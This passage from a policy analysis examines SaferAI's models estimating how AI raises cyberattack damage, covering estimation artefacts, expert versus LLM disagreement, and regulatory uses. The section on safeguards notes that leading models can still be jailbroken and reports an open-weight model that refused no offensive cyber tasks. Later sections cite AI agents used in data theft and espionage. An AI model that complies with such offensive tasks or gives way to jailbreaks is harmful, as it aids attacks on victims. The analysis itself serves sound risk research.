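The other explanation is an artefact of the ranges. The estimators saw the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ones for attackers with AI. This can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. Take an invented risk factor with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, and suppose the estimator gives 5, 11 and 20 for attackers with AI. The PERT formula gives these averages:

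- **Baseline:** (1 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.5
- **With AI:** (5 + 4 × 11 + 20) / 6 = 11.5

The best guess for the number of attackers rose by 10% with AI, but the average fell by about half because the estimator no longer allowed for very high values. There is little justification for such a narrow range. If nobody knows how many attackers there are without AI, the number with AI should be even less certain.

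*Scalable Delphi* provides some later evidence that language models give ranges that are too narrow. When its models predicted AI systems' benchmark scores, the true score fell within their plausible range in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The same problem affected scenarios in which total risk rose. Barrett and colleagues found that some risk factors fell in the data theft, access-selling and denial-of-service scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed these decreases. The study may therefore understate the uplift in these scenarios. The problem also makes the nine ratios harder to compare, since a scenario with a very lopsided baseline can show less uplift just because the estimators replaced its ranges with narrower ones. Asking the LLM estimators to produce their own baseline would help separate this effect from their beliefs about AI.

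### Where the human experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in few new gangs, because the hardest part of entering the business is getting an established ransomware operator to accept you. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator, or existing gangs to switch to this kind of attack.

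The experts also discussed whether gangs that could attack more often would want to, given the attention it might attract. They disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some pointed out that company policy often determines whether a victim pays, whatever the attacker says.

Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, but disagreement about probabilities did not, perhaps because probabilities cannot go above 100%. The human estimates of total risk also put more weight on extremely large losses at higher levels of AI ability. SaferAI calculates uplift from the average of the simulated values, which is higher than at least three quarters of them.

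An expert whose best guesses are far from the group average has reason to be less certain and give wider ranges. Barrett and colleagues checked whether experts did this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much more than others. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one risk factor, regardless of difficulty.

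The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench results than with Cybench results. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the five BountyBench tasks the experts saw covered a wider range of difficulty.

### Human experts compared with language models

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

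That gap can greatly change the total because the model multiplies four risk factors, three of which are quantities. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 3% of the human figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), even if both groups agreed on every probability. This is an extreme case, but Barrett and colleagues report that the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk can differ by more than a factor of ten.

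The LLM estimators' estimates also differed less from one another than the humans' did, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with AI ability. They sometimes gave a lower estimate of uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the study assumed it could solve all the easier ones too.

If the human experts' estimates are more accurate, the study probably underestimates risk in the eight scenarios that rely on LLM estimates. Barrett and colleagues consider this possible and note that in SaferAI's earlier tests, LLM estimates were also closest to those of the more conservative experts.

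*Scalable Delphi*, which shares a co-author with the cyber study, later repeated the ransomware exercise with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their estimates were also close to the human ones for probabilities and further away for quantities, but their quantities were not always lower. The table shows their median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task, alongside the most likely values from SaferAI's own estimators. The last column is the product of the two estimates divided by the baseline of 2,000 attempts (10 gangs making 200 each).

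| Estimator | Number of gangs | Attempts per gang | Volume uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI) | 18 | 250 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 4.2 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 79 |

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 listed much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and the limited capacity of ransomware operators, but gave very different estimates of how many new gangs would overcome them. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of persona. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. Comparing SaferAI's five personas therefore shows little about how much its results depend on the use of Sonnet 4.5.

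One gap between the human experts' estimates and the models' came from ambiguous wording rather than disagreement about AI. The question about ransom size could mean the average payment by victims who pay, $550,000, or the average across all victims, $165,000. The human experts used the higher figure, but four of the five personas on each of the two models started from the lower one. With clearer wording, all ten personas started close to $550,000. GPT-5.1's first-round median for the hardest Cybench task was then $700,000, near the human experts' $750,000, while Opus 4.1's was $1 million.

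The human estimates are also an uncertain standard. *Scalable Delphi* reports that in the pilot by Murray and colleagues, two panels of experts who answered the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by 5 points.

The human experts in the cyber study may also have disagreed with the baseline. In the first round, they considered an AI that could solve only the three easiest of BountyBench's 47 tasks. Their average estimates were already 22 gangs and 354 attempts per gang, nearly four times the baseline number of attacks. Such a weak AI seems unlikely to have that effect. If some experts thought that SaferAI had started with too few gangs or attempts, the study's estimate of AI uplift includes their correction to the baseline.

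## What can policymakers use the model for, and what stands in the way?

Barrett and colleagues suggest uses of the model for four groups. Regulators could set limits on expected damage, and AI companies could weigh that damage when deciding whether to develop or release an AI model. Evaluation designers could look for the missing tests that leave the estimates most uncertain. Defenders could spend their money on countering the steps of an attack where AI helps most.

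The authors advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They think the results can already support relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first, although the ranking of the scenarios partly reflects how a language model chose its ranges. Evaluators depend least on the figures being accurate. For example, amateur phishing showed the largest increase, but neither of the benchmarks used in the model tests it, so a phishing benchmark would be useful whatever the true increase is.

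### Rules that need an estimate

Governments and companies have written rules that are hard to apply without estimating harm. In Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most advanced models agree to use "state of the art" methods for systemic risk modeling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts have no consensus on them. A company could therefore describe a few scenarios in words and argue that this meets the standard. Regulators could at least compare that description with SaferAI's published method.

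Some companies face the same difficulty because of how they define the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) surveys companies' thresholds. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold when it gives enough help with major cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". To know whether a model has reached it, the company has to estimate the expected harm and decide how much counts as severe.

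A dollar estimate would also let a regulator compare the cost of a safeguard with the damage it prevents, which a rule about "meaningful" assistance can't do. Under the model's most likely values for ransomware against small and medium firms, late-2025 AI raises yearly damage from $102 million to about 2.4 times that amount, an increase of roughly $143 million. If the gangs are all alike, a safeguard that keeps half of them from using the AI would prevent about $70 million in damage a year.

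### Many small losses or one huge one

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. *Open Problems* (Jackson et al.) summarizes these as risks that could contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. SaferAI's study measures harm only in dollars, so it can't help with the death threshold. It looks better suited to the damage threshold, but it estimates a different quantity.

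For ransomware against small firms, the study's range at the late-2025 level reaches $1.75 billion a year. That is more than SB 53's figure, but it is the total for all the gangs' attacks, and a typical attack costs less than $1 million. If attackers sabotaged a power supplier once every five years on average, and one in 20 of those successes cost $5 billion while the rest cost very little, expected damage would be about $50 million a year. That is half the ransomware baseline, yet this is the scenario that could produce a billion-dollar event.

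To apply SB 53's criterion, a regulator needs the chance of at least one such event. If successful attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, and a share *q* of them cost more than $1 billion, the chance in any year is:

**P(at least one event above $1 billion) = 1 − e^(−λq)**

In the sabotage example, λ is 0.2 and *q* is 0.05, which gives about 1% a year. SaferAI's models can supply λ but not *q*, because their damage ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and leave out how losses vary from one victim to the next.

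An average should in principle include rare disasters, but Barrett and colleagues concede that experts find such events hard to judge intuitively, and that damage per attack probably has a long tail of extreme losses. They suggest modelling the tail separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a given amount. SaferAI would need to add that probability before its models could be much use in applying SB 53.

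### Uptake so far

SaferAI says it has begun working with the European Commission and AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test AI) to help organisations develop their own risk models. No official body appears to have set a threshold using the nine models.

*Open Problems*, published in September 2026, came out of a workshop with 22 experts and treats SaferAI's method as one of two leading proposals. The paper is a sign of interest in the method but hardly an independent endorsement, because four of its eleven authors work at SaferAI and another three helped write the other proposal.

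In August 2026 SaferAI published a risk evaluation of GLM-5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai with openly downloadable weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by just a few months on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. These findings concern capability and refusals, which are inputs to a risk model rather than estimates of yearly damage.

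If regulators adopted numerical limits, they would have to decide who does the estimating. A company can't easily reinterpret a limit of, say, $100 million, but it could choose assumptions that keep its estimate below the limit, such as a smaller number of ransomware gangs. An outsider can see such an assumption and object to it, which is an advantage over a vague threshold.

Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to produce at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators to check them against independent information. The paper adds that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Participants also expected policymakers to trust language models' estimates less than human ones. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on estimates from Anthropic's Claude, which would raise a conflict-of-interest concern if they were used in a rule that applied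 to Anthropic.

### Defenders who don't adapt

SaferAI's models hold defences constant while attackers' AI improves. Barrett and colleagues argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and say they could readily extend the models to include defence. One of the two works they cite on the speed of adoption is about biology.

Even slow adoption by defenders could reduce risk substantially, because small changes multiply across the steps of an attack. If better security cut the attacker's chance of success by 5% at each of the nine uncertain steps in the small-firm ransomware scenario, the chance of completing the attack would fall by 37%. The 2.4-fold increase in damage would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

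The other leading proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds* by Jackson and colleagues, includes defences from the start. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published it in January 2026. Like SaferAI's model, it uses Bayesian networks, but it puts less emphasis on the individual steps of an attack. Its network covers the wider situation, including security controls, and estimates whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a risk threshold. Crossing the threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. The paper's phishing case study covers AI-enabled countermeasures as well as the ways AI helps attackers. The paper doesn't propose a single definitive threshold.

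This suits a regulator's question better, but the extra detail requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and one that depends on ten others needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

Modellers could simulate individual attackers and defenders to capture the contest between them, but this would require even more assumptions. They could instead keep the simple version of the model and update it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to do so.

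### Safeguards that don't work

The study also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous abilities. Barrett and colleagues defend this by noting that people can still jailbreak leading models, or trick them into ignoring their restrictions. They would account for better safeguards by adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the increase in risk caused by AI, since attackers without that access can still use their existing methods.

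By 2026 the assumption suited some AI models much better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, as The Next Web reported, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. A criminal refused by Claude can switch to GLM-5.2 and lose only a few months of AI progress. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that openly releasing a model's weights rules out many of the measures that developers of closed models use to detect and disrupt misuse.

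The best open-weight model's benchmark score may be the most relevant one for forecasting total damage, at least from attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. If a company used the study to decide whether to release a well-protected model, the study's assumption would exaggerate the harm.

Using a no-AI baseline would also exaggerate the damage a new model adds, because attackers already have AI. In the ransomware example, a model at the saturated level leads to 5.3 times the damage done without AI, but only about 2.2 times the damage done with AI at the late-2025 level. A company releasing such a model should use the second comparison if attackers already have late-2025 AI.

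### Attacks outside the nine scenarios

A company or regulator would want to know how a new AI model changes cyber risk as a whole. Barrett and colleagues say assessing this would take many more scenarios, because they often had to define their scenarios narrowly to make the estimates more accurate.

Barrett and colleagues had trouble estimating harm even within their nine scenarios. In the one where attackers sell access to other criminals, much of the harm comes after the sale. They estimated this later harm more roughly than the rest and counted only ransomware, although buyers could use the stolen credentials in other ways. They suggest linking scenarios together in future, and say that entirely new kinds of attack would require a different approach.

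*Open Problems* suggests treating many current risk models as lower bounds because they leave out many scenarios. A lower bound can still help defenders choose between countermeasures, but a regulator who wants assurance that a risk stays below a limit needs an upper bound.

The warning applies to total dollars if the individual estimates aren't too high, but not to the uplift ratios, because those come only from attacks in which SaferAI expected AI to make a difference.

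### Why it is hard to check against real losses

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, though it plans to and has asked for help from people with access to incident data. Better access would solve only part of the problem, because sources disagree widely about losses and public records of software vulnerabilities usually don't show whether an attack involved AI.

The model's scenarios also don't match the categories used in loss statistics. For example, no standard statistic covers ten-person gangs that exploit a software flaw to steal and encrypt the data of firms with $10–50 million in revenue. A researcher could estimate those losses from general ransomware statistics, but would need rough percentages like those SaferAI used to estimate the number of gangs. Checking the model against that estimate would therefore share some of the model's weaknesses.

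Cybercrime also changes for other reasons. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt victims' systems and steal their data, but now it increasingly only steals data. Attacks that only steal data fall outside SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, even if they do as much damage.

Chainalysis, whose ransom total SaferAI used as a check, found that ransomware payments fell by about 36% between 2023 and 2024. If AI multiplied damage by 2.4 in some later year while other changes reduced it by 36%, recorded losses would rise by a factor of only about 1.5. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it, and that gets harder as more attackers use AI routinely.

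SaferAI wanted estimates that later evidence could prove wrong, but its range for expected ransomware damage is so wide that few plausible loss figures would contradict it. A disagreement about one step would be easier to settle. In *Open Problems*, Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers test individual parts of a risk model in controlled trials.

They also suggest varying the inputs to see whether the most important factors stay the same, and comparing models built on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of total damage but rank the same countermeasures in the same order, a defender can have more confidence in the ranking. Both models could still be wrong in the same way, for example if they take their estimates from the same language model.

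### AI since October 2025

The late-2025 level is now well out of date. In August 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lower. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. CyberGym is not one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, so this score can't be entered into the risk models.

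In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80–90% of the tactical work to AI, as Jackson and colleagues recount in *Toward Risk Thresholds*. SaferAI's LLM estimators had generated arguments that AI might slow state spies down. This group relied on AI heavily, but the campaign doesn't show how much damage AI added.

SaferAI fixed each scenario's attacker and target in advance and ruled out pairings that seemed unrealistic in 2025. Some of those pairings may need reconsidering, because earlier that year a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms.

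Once an AI can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the saturated estimates become the better guide to the risk from attackers who have full access to it. Those are the study's highest estimates, so further AI progress does not change the result.

Jakub Kryś, the SaferAI co-author, has said that the main limitation of the current approach is probably its reliance on two benchmarks. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks), analysis of transcripts, incident trackers and other public evidence. Ranges resemble real attacks more closely than isolated exercises, but a range without active defenders has the same gap as SaferAI's models. Ranges could also become too easy for AI, as benchmarks increasingly are. The cost of a successful attack might stay informative for longer, since it can keep falling after AI succeeds every time.
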